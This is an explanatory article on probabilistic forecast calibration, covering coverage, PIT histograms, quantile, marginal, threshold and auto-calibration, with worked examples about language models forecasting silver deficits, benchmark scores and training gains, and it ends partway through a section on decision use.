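# Quantile calibration and full probabilistic calibration in checking the numeric uncertainty AI models report

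## The numbers being checked, and how a forecast is compared with an outcome

A probabilistic forecast of an unknown number spreads probability over the values the number might take. Forecast verification is the branch of statistics that compares such forecasts with outcomes. Meteorologists developed much of it, and economists and financial risk managers also use it. Its central idea is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a probability of 90%, about nine in ten of them happen. Language models now forecast markets, the test scores of other AI systems and the results of experiments that nobody has run yet, and the same tests apply to their forecasts.

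A model might state, for example:

- The world's silver deficit in 2027 will lie between −21 and 61 million ounces, with probability 90%.
- A certain AI system will score 62 out of 100 on a new benchmark, a standard set of test tasks.
- A certain change to a training recipe will improve the trained model by 0.010 bits per byte.

These figures are hypothetical, but researchers have asked language models each kind of question. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions, including one about the silver deficit in 2025. A deficit is the amount by which demand exceeds supply, so a negative figure means a surplus. The research firm Metals Focus thinks a small surplus is possible in 2027, according to *Silver market remains resilient despite price volatility and weakening industrial demand* (Christensen, 2026).

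Silver also shows that sources can disagree about an outcome. The benchmark's recorded answer for 2025 is 117.6 million ounces. Metals Focus puts the deficit for the same year at 54 million, and HSBC's estimate is 140 million, according to EconoTimes' *HSBC Sees Limited 2027 Silver Gains as Supply Rises, Report Says* (2026). If a model had given a range of 80 to 130 million, it would contain the benchmark's figure but neither of the others. A checkable question therefore names the source of the outcome and the date of the figure.

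In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict the score that GPT-4 or GPT-4o had obtained on a benchmark, using a common scale from 0 to 100. The models received a written description of the benchmark and its experimental set-up, but not the benchmark's name. Each answer was a single number with no range.

The training example follows *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Bits per byte measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The gain is the score of a reference run minus the score after the change. Because the same change can give different results from run to run, Wang and colleagues asked for the median of the possible gains. For one variant of an optimizer (the rule that updates a model's weights during training), the forecasting model predicted a gain of −0.035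 and the measured gain was −0.036, meaning the variant did worse than the reference run.

### Distributions, quantiles and intervals

A predictive distribution is the fullest statement a forecaster can make about an unknown number. Forecasters usually write it as a cumulative distribution function, F, where F(y) is the probability that the outcome will be y or less. Suppose the model's forecast for the silver deficit is a normal distribution centred at 20 million ounces, with a standard deviation of 25 million. Then F(20) is 0.5, and F(0) is 0.21, which means a 21% chance of balance or surplus.

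Reading the same curve in the other direction, from a probability to a value, gives a quantile. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2022) defines the (lower) α-quantile as the smallest value at which F reaches α. In the silver forecast, the 0.05-quantile is −21, the 0.5-quantile or median is 20, and the 0.95-quantile is 61. The gains that Wang and colleagues collected are medians, so each is one quantile of a distribution that the model did not report.

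A prediction interval is the range between two quantiles. The range from −21 to 61 contains 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 of the forecast's probability. The range between the 0.02-quantile and the 0.92-quantile also contains 0.90, so a reader given only "90%" cannot tell which range the forecaster meant. By convention, a 90% interval usually means the central one, which leaves 5% on each side.

A prediction interval is a range for the next outcome, whereas a confidence interval is a range for a parameter, a fixed feature of the process such as the average gain from a training change over all possible runs. Suppose a laboratory trains a model 100 times with the same change, and the gains average 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.010. The 90% confidence interval for the long-run average is about 0.008 to 0.012. The 90% prediction interval for the next run is about −0.007 to 0.027, roughly ten times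 as wide, because single runs vary around the average even when the laboratory knows that average precisely. With 10,000 runs, the confidence interval would shrink to a tenth of its width, but the prediction interval would hardly change. People use the terms loosely, and Qin and Andriushchenko write "confidence intervals" when they define their measure, although they score whether a range contained an outcome.

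That measure is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. For N questions with lower bounds lᵢ, upper bounds uᵢ and outcomes yᵢ,

coverage = (number of questions with lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ uᵢ) / N.

The best of the 11 models reached 79.1% coverage against a target of 90%. Coverage alone is a poor goal because, as Qin and Andriushchenko note, a model that always answers "between minus infinity and plus infinity" has perfect coverage but gives its user no information.

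Such a model lacks sharpness, which is the narrowness of the predictive distributions. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so anyone can compute it before the outcomes are known. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, a conference talk by Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2004), gives a simple criterion by which a method is sharp if its prediction intervals are shorter on average than those of a naive forecast.

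### The probability integral transform

An interval gives only a hit or a miss. A full distribution allows a finer comparison through the probability integral transform (PIT), F(Y), which is the forecast's cumulative distribution function F evaluated at the outcome Y. Suppose the forecast for the 2027 silver deficit is a normal distribution with a mean of 20 million ounces and a standard deviation of 25 million, and the agreed source puts the deficit at 35 million. The outcome is then (35 − 20)/25 = 0.6 standard deviations above the mean. A standard normal variable falls at or below 0.6 with probability 0.726, so the PIT is 0.726. This means the forecast gave a 72.6% probability to a deficit of 35 million ounces or less.

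The PIT alone determines whether each central interval contains the outcome. The 90% interval contains it if the PIT lies between 0.05 and 0.95, and the 50% interval contains it if the PIT lies between 0.25 and 0.75. With a PIT of 0.726, both intervals contain the outcome.

If outcomes really are random draws from the stated distributions, PIT values are uniform between 0 and 1, meaning that every stretch of a given length is equally likely. The proof is short. Let F be continuous and strictly increasing, let Y be a draw from F, and pick any u between 0 and 1. The PIT is at most u exactly when Y is at most the u-quantile, F⁻¹(u). Hence

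P(F(Y) ≤ u) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = F(F⁻¹(u)) = u.

A variable that falls at or below u with probability u, for every u, is uniform.

This argument does not depend on the shape of F or its units. The transform is useful in practice mainly because forecasts in ounces, benchmark points and bits per byte all produce PIT values on the same scale, so a checker can put them in one histogram.

When Y instead comes from some other distribution G, the same steps give P(F(Y) ≤ u) = G(F⁻¹(u)), which generally differs from u. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, simulated 100,000 outcomes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One of their forecasts had the correct mean but a standard deviation of only 0.75. Its 0.05-quantile is −1.23, and 10.9% of the true distribution lies below that value instead of 5%. The same share lies above the 0.95-quantile, so the 90% interval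 covers only about 78% of outcomes. The PIT histogram is U-shaped, with too many values near 0 and 1.

Some distributions have jumps, and the formula then needs a small repair. A benchmark of 50 equally weighted questions can only produce scores in steps of 2 points, so F climbs in steps as well and F(Y) cannot be uniform. The remedy, which Gneiting and Resin build into their definition, is to pick a random point within the step:

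PIT = F(Y−) + U × (F(Y) − F(Y−)),

where F(Y−) is the probability of a value strictly below the outcome and U is a separate random number, uniform between 0 and 1. If a forecast gives probability 0.42 to scores below 62 and 0.57 to scores of 62 or less, and the system scores 62, a draw of U = 0.4 gives a PIT of 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.48.

### Why a single outcome settles so little

A PIT of 0.726 is almost no evidence for or against the silver forecast. If a forecast is perfect, every PIT value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so 0.726 is no better a sign than 0.1 or 0.5. A deficit of 70 million ounces would have fallen outside the 90% interval, but even a perfect forecaster misses such intervals one time in ten. Thorarinsdottir (2021) states in the lecture slides *Forecast evaluation I* that one forecast-observation pair cannot be used to assess calibration. The exception is an outcome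 that the forecast had all but ruled out. For example, a deficit of 145 million ounces would lie five standard deviations above the centre, and the forecast gives less than one chance in three million to a deficit at least that large.

The near-exact prediction of the optimizer's effect has the same weakness. The predicted effect was −0.035 and the measured effect was −0.036, but the prediction is a median with no spread around it, so it has no PIT. A calibration test can use only the fact that the outcome fell below the stated median, as half of all outcomes should.

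A set of forecasts can provide strong evidence of miscalibration even when no single miss is suspicious. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, imagines a forecaster who gives medians for unrelated quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury, and then learns that 80% of the true values exceed them. If the medians were right and the quantities independent, each value would exceed its median with probability one half. The probability that at least 16 of 20 values would do so is about 0.6%, and the probability that at least 80 of 100 would is about six in ten billion.

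For this reason the theory treats forecast and outcome as a random pair, (F, Y), which a checker observes many times. Gneiting and Resin call the underlying probability model a prediction space. The forecast is random too, because a forecaster states different distributions on different occasions, perhaps a wide one for silver and a narrow one for a routine training change. Calibration is then a property of the joint distribution of F and Y, and the kinds of calibration differ in which pairs they group together. In practice the checker has n distributions and their n outcomes, which give n PIT values.

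### From Dawid to "sharpness subject to calibration"

The use of PIT values to judge forecasters goes back to *Present Position and Potential Developments* (Dawid, 1984), which introduced the "prequential" approach, a name made from "predictive" and "sequential". In later slides, *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, Dawid says that the assessment of a forecasting system should depend only on the forecasts it actually made and on the outcomes, not on what it would have predicted in other circumstances or on the theory behind it. This principle suits language models well, because a checker doesn't need to know how a model arrived at its numbers. Dawid also requires "no peeping", which means that the forecast must be made before anybody observes the value.

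Economists took up the idea in the 1990s, when banks began to forecast whole distributions of portfolio values. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, pointed out that checking 90% intervals does not show whether the intervals at other levels are right, and that checking every level separately would be daunting. The PIT, which they trace back at least to Rosenblatt in 1952, checks all levels at once. They also proved that if forecasts are made in sequence and each distribution is the true one given everything observed so far, the PIT values are independent as well as uniform.

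Diebold and colleagues used decision theory to justify aiming at the true distribution. Someone who picks the action with the lowest expected loss does at least as well with the true distribution as with any other, whatever the losses are. When two distributions are both wrong, which one works better can depend on the user's losses. Nobody observes the true distribution, even after the event, so forecasters use the probability integral transform (PIT) to check a forecast instead of comparing it with the true distribution directly. Diebold and colleagues preferred histograms to formal tests of uniformity because a test that rejects a forecast generally doesn't show what is wrong with it.

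A flat PIT histogram is weaker evidence than this literature had assumed. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated a simplified weather service. On each occasion, a number μ, the current state of the atmosphere, is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome is then drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster looks at μ and states that second distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always states the long-run distribution of outcomes, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Over 10,000 occasions, both forecasters had essentially flat PIT histograms.

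Both forecasters' 90% intervals also cover 90% of outcomes in the long run, but the ideal forecaster's are 3.29 units wide and the climatological forecaster's are 4.65. Gneiting and colleagues therefore proposed that a forecaster maximise the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration. Calibration has to come first because a climatological forecaster who halved the width of every interval would be sharper than the ideal forecaster, but the intervals would contain only 59% of outcomes.

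## What each kind of calibration requires, and which implies which

Some kinds of calibration pool all of a forecaster's cases, so an error on one case can cancel an error on another. Others pool only cases in which the forecaster stated the same number, or the same whole distribution. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) gives the most complete account of these conditions, building on an earlier one by Gneiting and Resin.

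In the formulas below, P is the joint distribution of the forecast F and the outcome Y, F⁻¹(α) is the forecast's α-quantile, and a vertical bar means "among the cases where". All forecasts are continuous, meaning F has no jumps, until the discussion of discrete outcomes near the end.

### Conditions on all the cases together

The weakest condition is correct coverage at one level. For 90% intervals with lower bound L and upper bound U, it requires

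P(L ≤ Y ≤ U) = 0.90.

This is what Qin and Andriushchenko measured for language models. It doesn't show which side the misses fall on, or whether intervals at other levels are right. Suppose an AI system's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 60 points and a standard deviation of 10, and a model always forecasts a normal distribution with a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 11.2. The central 90% interval of the forecast runs from 46.6 to 83.4 and contains 90% of the scores. But 9% of scores fall below it and 1% above it, instead of 5% on each side, and 69% of scores fall below the forecast median of 65.

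Unconditional quantile calibration would expose this model. It requires that, over all forecasts together,

P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(α)) = α for every α between 0 and 1.

PIT calibration requires the probability integral transform to be uniform:

P(F(Y) ≤ u) = u for every u between 0 and 1.

For continuous forecasts these two conditions are the same. Take first the case in which every F is strictly increasing. Applying F to both sides of Y ≤ F⁻¹(α) gives F(Y) ≤ α, and applying F⁻¹ leads back again. So the outcome lies at or below the stated α-quantile exactly when the PIT is at most α, whichever distribution the forecaster stated on that occasion. The two events are one event, and

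P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(α)) = P(F(Y) ≤ α).

At every level α, unconditional quantile calibration requires the left side to equal α, and PIT calibration requires the right side to equal α.

A continuous F can also have a flat stretch, a range of values to which the forecast gives no probability. An outcome in that range can lie above the α-quantile and still have F(Y) = α, so the two events may differ. The equivalence survives, because for any forecast Y < F⁻¹(α) exactly when F(Y) < α. If the quantiles are right at every level, it follows that

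P(F(Y) < α) ≤ α ≤ P(F(Y) ≤ α) for every α.

For any β above α, P(F(Y) ≤ α) is at most P(F(Y) < β), which is at most β. Letting β shrink towards α leaves α as the only possible value of P(F(Y) ≤ α), so the PIT is uniform. Conversely, if the PIT is uniform, P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(α)) lies between P(F(Y) < α) and P(F(Y) ≤ α), which both equal α.

A checker who has compared every quantile level with the outcomes therefore learns nothing more from a PIT histogram, and vice versa. But the number of levels checked does matter. Suppose a model states only its 0.05-, 0.25-, 0.5-, 0.75- and 0.95-quantiles, and the right share of outcomes falls below each one. This fixes the share of outcomes in each of the six ranges the quantiles create, but not where in each range the outcomes fall. For example, a fifth of the outcomes should lie between the 0.75- and 0.95-quantiles, but all of them could be just above the 0.75-quantile.

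Marginal calibration also pools all the cases, but it compares a different pair of things. It requires

E[F(y)] = P(Y ≤ y) for every y,

where E is the average over all forecasts. If 30% of all scores are 50 or less, the forecasts must on average give a probability of 30% to a score of 50 or less. Nothing in the condition depends on whether the forecaster matched the right distribution to the right case.

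### Conditions on cases with similar forecasts

Threshold calibration fixes a value t and groups the cases by the probability they give to staying at or below it:

P(Y ≤ t | F(t) = p) = p for every t and p.

For example, among the benchmarks where a model gave an 80% probability to a score of at most 70, 80% of the scores should be at most 70. The condition treats a forecast of a number as a set of yes-or-no forecasts, one for each threshold, and requires each one to be calibrated.

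Conditional quantile calibration fixes a level α instead and groups the cases by the stated quantile:

P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(α) | F⁻¹(α) = q) = α for every α and q.

Among the benchmarks with a stated 0.9-quantile of 75, nine scores in ten should be at most 75.

Auto-calibration groups the cases by the whole distribution:

P(Y ≤ y | F) = F(y) for every y.

Auto-calibration requires that whenever the forecaster states a particular distribution, outcomes follow that distribution. For continuous forecasts, this means the PIT is uniform within each group of identical forecasts. Mixing different forecasts in one group weakens the condition. *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* (Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2025) discusses a forecasting method that sorts cases into bins and achieves PIT calibration within each bin, and notes that this is still weaker than auto-calibration.

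No condition that uses only forecasts and outcomes is stronger than auto-calibration. Stronger conditions also need information about the cases. For instance, a checker could require the stated distributions to be right separately for mathematics benchmarks and coding benchmarks. Researchers call conditions of this kind multicalibration. An auto-calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. The climatological forecaster in the weather simulation is auto-calibrated, even though it states the same long-run distribution every time.

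In practice, forecasters seldom state exactly the same distribution twice. If all the distributions in a sample differ, each group contains only one outcome, which is too few to check a distribution against. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, use isotonic calibration instead, which relies on the assumption that outcomes tend to be higher where the forecasts are higher. Isotonic calibration is weaker than auto-calibration, but it implies both threshold calibration and conditional quantile calibration.

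### A model that passes on average and is wrong on every task

Suppose a language model predicts scores on equal numbers of type A and type B tasks. It predicts a uniform distribution from 20 to 60 for every type A task and from 40 to 80 for every type B task. The true scores are uniform from 20 to 40 on type A and from 60 to 80 on type B.

For type A the forecast is F(y) = (y − 20)/40, so scores between 20 and 40 produce PIT values spread evenly from 0 to 0.5. For type B it is F(y) = (y − 40)/40, so scores between 60 and 80 produce PIT values spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. Each type makes up half the cases, so the pooled PIT is exactly uniform.

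By the equivalence, every quantile must also be right on average. The stated 0.9-quantile is 56 for type A, with all type A scores below it, and 76 for type B, with 80% of type B scores below it, so the average share below is 90%. The stated 0.1-quantile is 24 for type A, with 20% of scores below it, and 44 for type B, with none below it, so the average is 10%. In general, the share of type A scores below the stated α-quantile is 2α when α is at most one half and 100% when α is larger. For type B, the share is zero when α is at most one half and 2α − 1 when α is larger, so the two shares average to α in both cases.

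Central intervals have the right coverage even within each type. On type A, the central 90% interval runs from 22 to 58, and the only scores that miss it are the tenth between 20 and 22. On type B, the interval runs from 42 to 78, and the only misses are the tenth of scores between 78 and 80. In general, a central interval with probability c misses a share 1 − c of the scores on each type, all at the lower end on type A and all at the upper end on type B. A checker who measures the coverage of central intervals separately for each type will therefore find no error at any level.

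Yet the model's stated distribution is wrong on every task. When it states uniform(20, 60), it gives a 50% chance to scores above 40, which never occur. Its 90% interval is 36 points wide, but the 18-point interval from 21 to 39 would have covered just as many scores. Threshold calibration fails because the model gives type A tasks a 25% chance of scoring above 50, and none do. Conditional quantile calibration also fails, because every score is below the stated median when that median is 40 and above it when it is 60.

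Marginal calibration also fails, and a checker can see this without knowing about the two types. The model's average forecast gives 25% probability to scores between 20 and 40, 50% to scores between 40 and 60, and 25% to scores between 60 and 80. But half of the true scores lie in the first range and half in the last.

The logarithmic score measures how much the failure worsens the forecasts. It is minus the logarithm of the density a forecast gave to the outcome, so lower is better. *Distribution Calibration for Regression* (Song, Diethe and colleagues, 2019) uses a formula that splits the expected score into a calibration loss and a refinement loss. The calibration loss is zero only if the forecasts are auto-calibrated. The refinement loss is the expected score that would remain after replacing each stated distribution with the actual distribution of the outcomes that follow it. The model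 in the example always gives the outcome a density of 1/40, so its score is ln 40, or 3.69. The refinement loss is ln 20, or 3.00, and the calibration loss is the difference, ln 2, or 0.69, which a uniform PIT histogram does not reveal.

### Which conditions imply which

Gneiting and Resin worked out the relations for continuous forecasts that strictly increase over a shared range of values. For a forecaster who chooses from a finite or countable list of such distributions:

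- Auto-calibration implies all the other conditions.
- Threshold calibration and conditional quantile calibration are equivalent, and they imply both PIT calibration and marginal calibration.
- PIT calibration is equivalent to unconditional quantile calibration and implies correct coverage at every level.
- PIT calibration does not imply marginal calibration, and marginal calibration does not imply PIT calibration.

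Most of the implications follow by averaging. Under auto-calibration, outcomes have distribution F among the cases with the same F, so the PIT is uniform in each of those groups. It is then uniform overall, because a mixture of uniform distributions is uniform. A group of cases with the same value of F(t) is a union of groups with the same F, so auto-calibration also implies threshold calibration. Averaging the threshold condition over all values of F(t) gives marginal calibration, and averaging the conditional quantile condition over all stated quantiles gives the unconditional one.

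The equivalence in the second item holds because both conditions group the cases in the same way. For a strictly increasing forecast, F(t) = α exactly when F⁻¹(α) = t. The cases where the forecast gives probability 0.9 to a score of at most 75 are therefore the cases where its 0.9-quantile is 75. Gneiting and Resin conjecture that the restriction to a countable list is unnecessary.

Two more forecasters in the weather simulation, where outcomes vary around a changing mean μ with variance 1, show that neither PIT calibration nor marginal calibration implies the other. In the version in *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011), an "unfocused" forecaster knows μ but states an equal mixture of the correct distribution and a copy of it shifted by one unit. The shift is to the right on half of the occasions and to the left on the other half. Write x = y − μ and let Φ be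 the standard normal distribution function. The forecast is ½(Φ(x) + Φ(x − 1)) after a right shift and ½(Φ(x) + Φ(x + 1)) after a left shift. If the first expression reaches the value u at x = a, the second reaches it at x = a − 1. The chance that the PIT is at most u is therefore the average of Φ(a) and Φ(a − 1), which is u. So the PIT is uniform, although the forecaster never states the right distribution. Marginal calibration fails because the average forecast has a variance of 2.5 and the outcomes have a variance of 2.

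A "sign-reversed" forecaster in the same paper states a normal distribution with variance 1 but mean −μ instead of μ. Because μ and −μ are equally likely, the average of these forecasts matches the overall distribution of outcomes, so marginal calibration holds. But the forecaster predicts high values when low ones are likely, and so the 90% intervals contain only about 54% of outcomes.

Although each condition catches errors that the other misses, the two together are still weaker than auto-calibration. Gneiting and Ranjan conjectured this, and Gneiting and Resin proved it with an example. In a version with test scores, a forecaster divides the range from 0 to 90 into three equal bands and gives one band a probability of 50% and the others 25% each. The forecaster favours each band equally often, and within a band both the forecasts and the scores are evenly spread. When the forecaster favours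 the low band, the true probabilities of the low, middle and high bands are 50%, 10% and 40%. When it favours the middle band they are 10%, 80% and 10%, and when it favours the high band they are 40%, 10% and 50%. The pooled PIT is uniform, and the forecasts and the scores both give each band one third on average. Yet the forecaster is badly underconfident when it favours the middle band. Threshold calibration also fails. When the forecaster favours the low band, the stated probability of a score of at most 45 is 62.5%, but such scores occur only 55% of the time.

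A forecaster can satisfy both threshold calibration and conditional quantile calibration without being auto-calibrated. Following another of Gneiting and Resin's examples, suppose a forecaster uses two distributions equally often. Both spread a probability of 50% evenly between 20 and 40. The first spreads the other 50% evenly between 40 and 60, and the second spreads it evenly between 40 and 80. After either forecast, half of the scores fall above 40 and follow the stated distribution there. But the scores below 40 all lie between 20 and 30 after the first forecast, and between 30 and 40 after the second. The two distributions have the same probabilities and quantiles below 40, so both conditions group the forecasts together there, and the errors cancel. The errors appear only when forecasts are grouped by their whole distribution, as auto-calibration requires.

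The table collects these forecasters.

| Forecaster | PIT | Marginal | Threshold and conditional quantile | Auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Climatological | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Two distributions with a shared lower half | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Three score bands | yes | yes | no | no |
| Unfocused | yes | no | no | no |
| Two task types | yes | no | no | no |
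| Sign-reversed | no | yes | no | no |

Auto-calibration guarantees that stated means, quantiles and threshold probabilities are right among the cases that share them, but it doesn't guarantee this for stated standard deviations. The ideal weather forecaster always states a variance of 1, so grouping the cases by stated variance puts them all in one group, where the outcomes have a variance of 2 because μ varies as well. A checker who compared these two variances would reject the ideal forecaster. The right comparison is between the stated variance and the variance of the forecast errors around each stated mean, which is 1 here.

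### The same names for different conditions

"Quantile calibration" has two meanings in this literature. Gneiting and Resin, as well as Resin and colleagues, use it for the conditional version, where the α-quantile must be right among cases with the same stated α-quantile. Song and colleagues use it for the unconditional version, as does the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021). Kock, Rodrigues and colleagues (2024) do too in *Calibrated Multivariate Regression with Localized PIT Mappings*, and note that this version is equivalent to PIT calibration under mild conditions. A claim that a model is "quantile calibrated" can therefore mean only that its PIT histogram is flat, or that it meets the stronger conditional requirement.

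Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, use "calibrated" for two different requirements. For yes-or-no outcomes, the definition is conditional on the stated probability, so events given probability p must happen a share p of the time. For numerical outcomes, they require P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(p)) = p for every p, which is unconditional quantile calibration and a much weaker requirement. Song and colleagues pointed out this difference a year later and proposed "distribution calibration", which is equivalent to auto-calibration, as the proper counterpart of the yes-or-no definition.

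"Marginal" has at least three meanings:

- In forecast verification, marginal calibration compares the average forecast with the overall distribution of outcomes.
- In much of machine learning, a marginal guarantee is one that holds on average over all cases. Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, use the word in this way for both coverage and PIT calibration, averaged over randomly drawn test inputs. The model with two task types has correct marginal coverage in this sense and fails marginal calibration in the first sense.
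- For outcomes that are categories, Resin and colleagues report a third use, in which "marginal calibration" means that each category's stated probability is right among the cases that share it. That is a conditional requirement.

"Threshold calibration" also has two definitions. The one given above comes from Henzi and colleagues in 2021. In the same year, Sahoo, Zhao, Chen and Ermon used the name for a stronger condition, which requires the PIT to be uniform among all cases with the same value of F(t). Gneiting and Resin call this strong threshold calibration and show that it is still weaker than auto-calibration. Because so many of these names have more than one meaning, it is safer to check a paper's formula than to rely on the name it uses.

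### Outcomes that move in steps

When a forecast has jumps, the same value is the quantile for a whole range of levels, so even a perfect forecaster cannot have exactly a share α of outcomes at or below the α-quantile for every α. Suppose a test has five questions, and an AI system answers each correctly with probability one half, independently of the others. A forecaster who knows this states a 0.05-quantile of 1 correct answer and a 0.95-quantile of 4. The range from 1 to 4 contains the result 93.75% of the time, which is above the nominal 90% even though the forecast has no fault. Pion and Vazquez show that central intervals generally hold more than their nominal probability when an endpoint coincides with a jump.

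Resin and colleagues therefore write unconditional quantile calibration as a pair of inequalities:

P(Y < F⁻¹(α)) ≤ α ≤ P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(α)) for every α.

PIT calibration, which uses the randomised PIT here, still implies unconditional quantile calibration, but the reverse implication fails. Suppose a forecaster gives "yes" a probability of 60% on half of the occasions and 40% on the rest, and "yes" happens 30% of the time after the first forecast and 70% after the second. Code "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1. For levels between 0.4 and 0.6, the stated quantile is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Overall, 35% of outcomes lie strictly below the stated quantile and 65% lie at or below it, so both inequalities hold, as they do at all other levels. The forecaster is therefore unconditionally quantile calibrated, even though it always gives the less likely outcome the higher probability.

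The conditional notions also lose some of their force. Gneiting and Resin give a forecast over three possible values that satisfies threshold calibration and conditional quantile calibration, although 45% of its randomised PIT values fall below 0.5 instead of 50%. To recover the lost implication, a checker can group the cases by stated quantile and examine the randomised PIT instead of the raw outcome:

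P(PIT ≤ α | F⁻¹(α) = q) = α for every α and q.

This condition, conditional exceedance probability calibration, implies both PIT calibration and conditional quantile calibration for every type of outcome. Whether it always implies threshold calibration is an open conjecture.

A forecast built from a few random draws has large jumps even when the outcome is continuous. For example, a forecaster might take nine independent draws from exactly the right distribution and give each drawn value a probability of one ninth. Resin and colleagues show that such forecasts are marginally calibrated but fail unconditional quantile calibration. If the outcome is ranked with the nine draws, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places, so 20% of the time it falls outside the range of the draws, where the forecast assigns no probability.

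With many questions or many draws the jumps become small, and the relations for continuous forecasts hold to a good approximation.

### Why yes-or-no forecasts are a special case

In a forecast of a yes-or-no event, such as a 70% chance of rain, the whole predictive distribution is a single number p. Grouping cases by stated probability therefore groups them by the whole distribution, so the usual calibration check, which plots the frequency of events against their stated probability, tests for auto-calibration.

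More surprisingly, PIT calibration is just as strong for these outcomes, as Gneiting and Ranjan proved. Suppose that among the cases with stated probability p, "yes" happens with frequency q. With "no" coded as 0 and "yes" as 1, the randomised PIT falls evenly between 0 and 1 − p after a "no" and evenly between 1 − p and 1 after a "yes". The density of the PIT values from these cases is (1 − q)/(1 − p) to the left of the point 1 − p and q/p to the right of it. At that point the density has a step of height

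q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (q − p)/(p(1 − p)),

which is zero only if q = p. Cases with a different stated probability have their step at a different point, so in the pooled histogram no step can cancel another. The histogram is flat only if every stated probability is right. Gneiting and Ranjan's full proof extends the argument to forecasters who use a continuous range of probabilities.

The model with two task types has a perfectly flat PIT histogram for scores. But the same forecasts imply a 25% probability that the score will be above 50 for type A tasks, where this never happens, and a 75% probability for type B tasks, where it always happens. The randomised PIT values for this yes-or-no question are far from uniform, because two thirds of them lie between 0.25 and 0.75, whereas a uniform distribution would put half of them there.

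A flat PIT histogram is evidence that each stated distribution can be trusted when forecasts are yes-or-no, but not when there are three possible outcomes, because two different distributions can then have PIT densities that step at the same point. In Gneiting and Ranjan's example, a forecaster gives the outcomes 0, 1 and 2 probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 on half of the occasions, and 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 on the other half. The true probabilities are 3/4, 1/4 and 0 after the first forecast, and 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8 after the second. At 0.5, the PIT density steps down from 1.5 to 0.5 in the first group and up from 0.5 to 1.5 in the second. The two groups together give a uniform PIT, even though both stated distributions are wrong.

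## How strong a test each use of the numbers needs

A forecaster can have a flat PIT histogram and still state the wrong distribution on every task. How much this matters depends on how people use the forecasts. Users treat some cases alike, for instance by adding them into one total or taking the same action on all of them, and errors that cancel among those cases do no harm. If users distinguish more finely between cases, errors have less room to cancel, so the forecasts need stronger calibration.

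| Use of the forecasts | Condition it needs |
|---|---|
| Promising a long-run miss rate | Coverage at that level |
| Estimating how many cases will pass a threshold | Marginal calibration |
| Acting on each case's stated chance of passing a threshold | Threshold calibration |
| Planning each case to a stated quantile | Conditional quantile calibration |
| Choosing cases by their forecasts, or minimising an arbitrary loss | Auto-calibration |
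| Choosing among competing candidates | Each outcome follows its own forecast, given all the forecasts |

A user who only ever looks at one threshold or one quantile level needs the condition to hold only there.

### Promises and totals

If a company promises that its model's 90% intervals will miss one outcome in ten in the long run, a test of coverage at 90% is enough. If it publishes intervals at many levels, or one-sided limits, PIT calibration is enough. The model with two task types would meet both standards, although its stated ranges (20 to 60 for type A, 40 to 80 for type B) are twice as wide as the true ones (20 to 40 and 60 to 80).

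The same model gets totals wrong. Suppose a laboratory wants to predict how many of an AI system's scores on 200 tasks, 100 of each type, will be above 65. It adds up the stated chances, 1 − F(65). This total is right on average if the mean stated chance equals the overall frequency, a condition called marginal calibration at 65. The model correctly gives type A tasks no chance of scoring above 65, but it gives type B tasks a chance of (80 − 65)/40 = 37.5%, when the true frequency is (80 − 65)/20 = 75%. The laboratory therefore expects 37.5 scores above 65 and gets about 75, even though the pooled PIT histogram is flat.

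Forecasts can add up to a good total even when they are individually poor. The sign-reversed weather forecaster, for example, gets individual days badly wrong, but its estimates of how many days will pass a threshold are right on average.

### Decisions about one case at a time

Now suppose the laboratory will need a harder replacement for any task on which the system scores above 65. Preparing a replacement in advance costs $10,000, and not having one when it is needed costs $20,000, so preparing saves money on average if the chance of a score above 65 is more than 50%. Because the model's stated chance for type B tasks is 37.5%, the laboratory never prepares for them. It expects to lose 0.375 × $20,000 = $7,500 on each one but loses $15,000 on average, which is $5,000 more than preparing would have cost.

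A laboratory facing different losses would use a different cut-off. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) gives the example of someone who takes an umbrella whenever the stated chance of rain exceeds 25%. People who follow such rules act the same way on all days with the same stated chance, which is why calibration compares forecasts with outcomes on those days. If events happen at the stated rate in every such group, the user can correctly compute the expected loss of either action, whatever the size of the possible losses. Choosing the action with the lower expected loss then does at least as well as any other rule based on the stated chance. When the event is that a number passes a threshold, this condition is called threshold calibration.

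The condition is also necessary if the costs can vary. The laboratory's predicted loss is wrong whenever the stated chances are wrong on average among the cases it leaves unprepared. If the prediction is right for every cut-off, the stated chances must be right on average among the cases between any two cut-offs, however close together.

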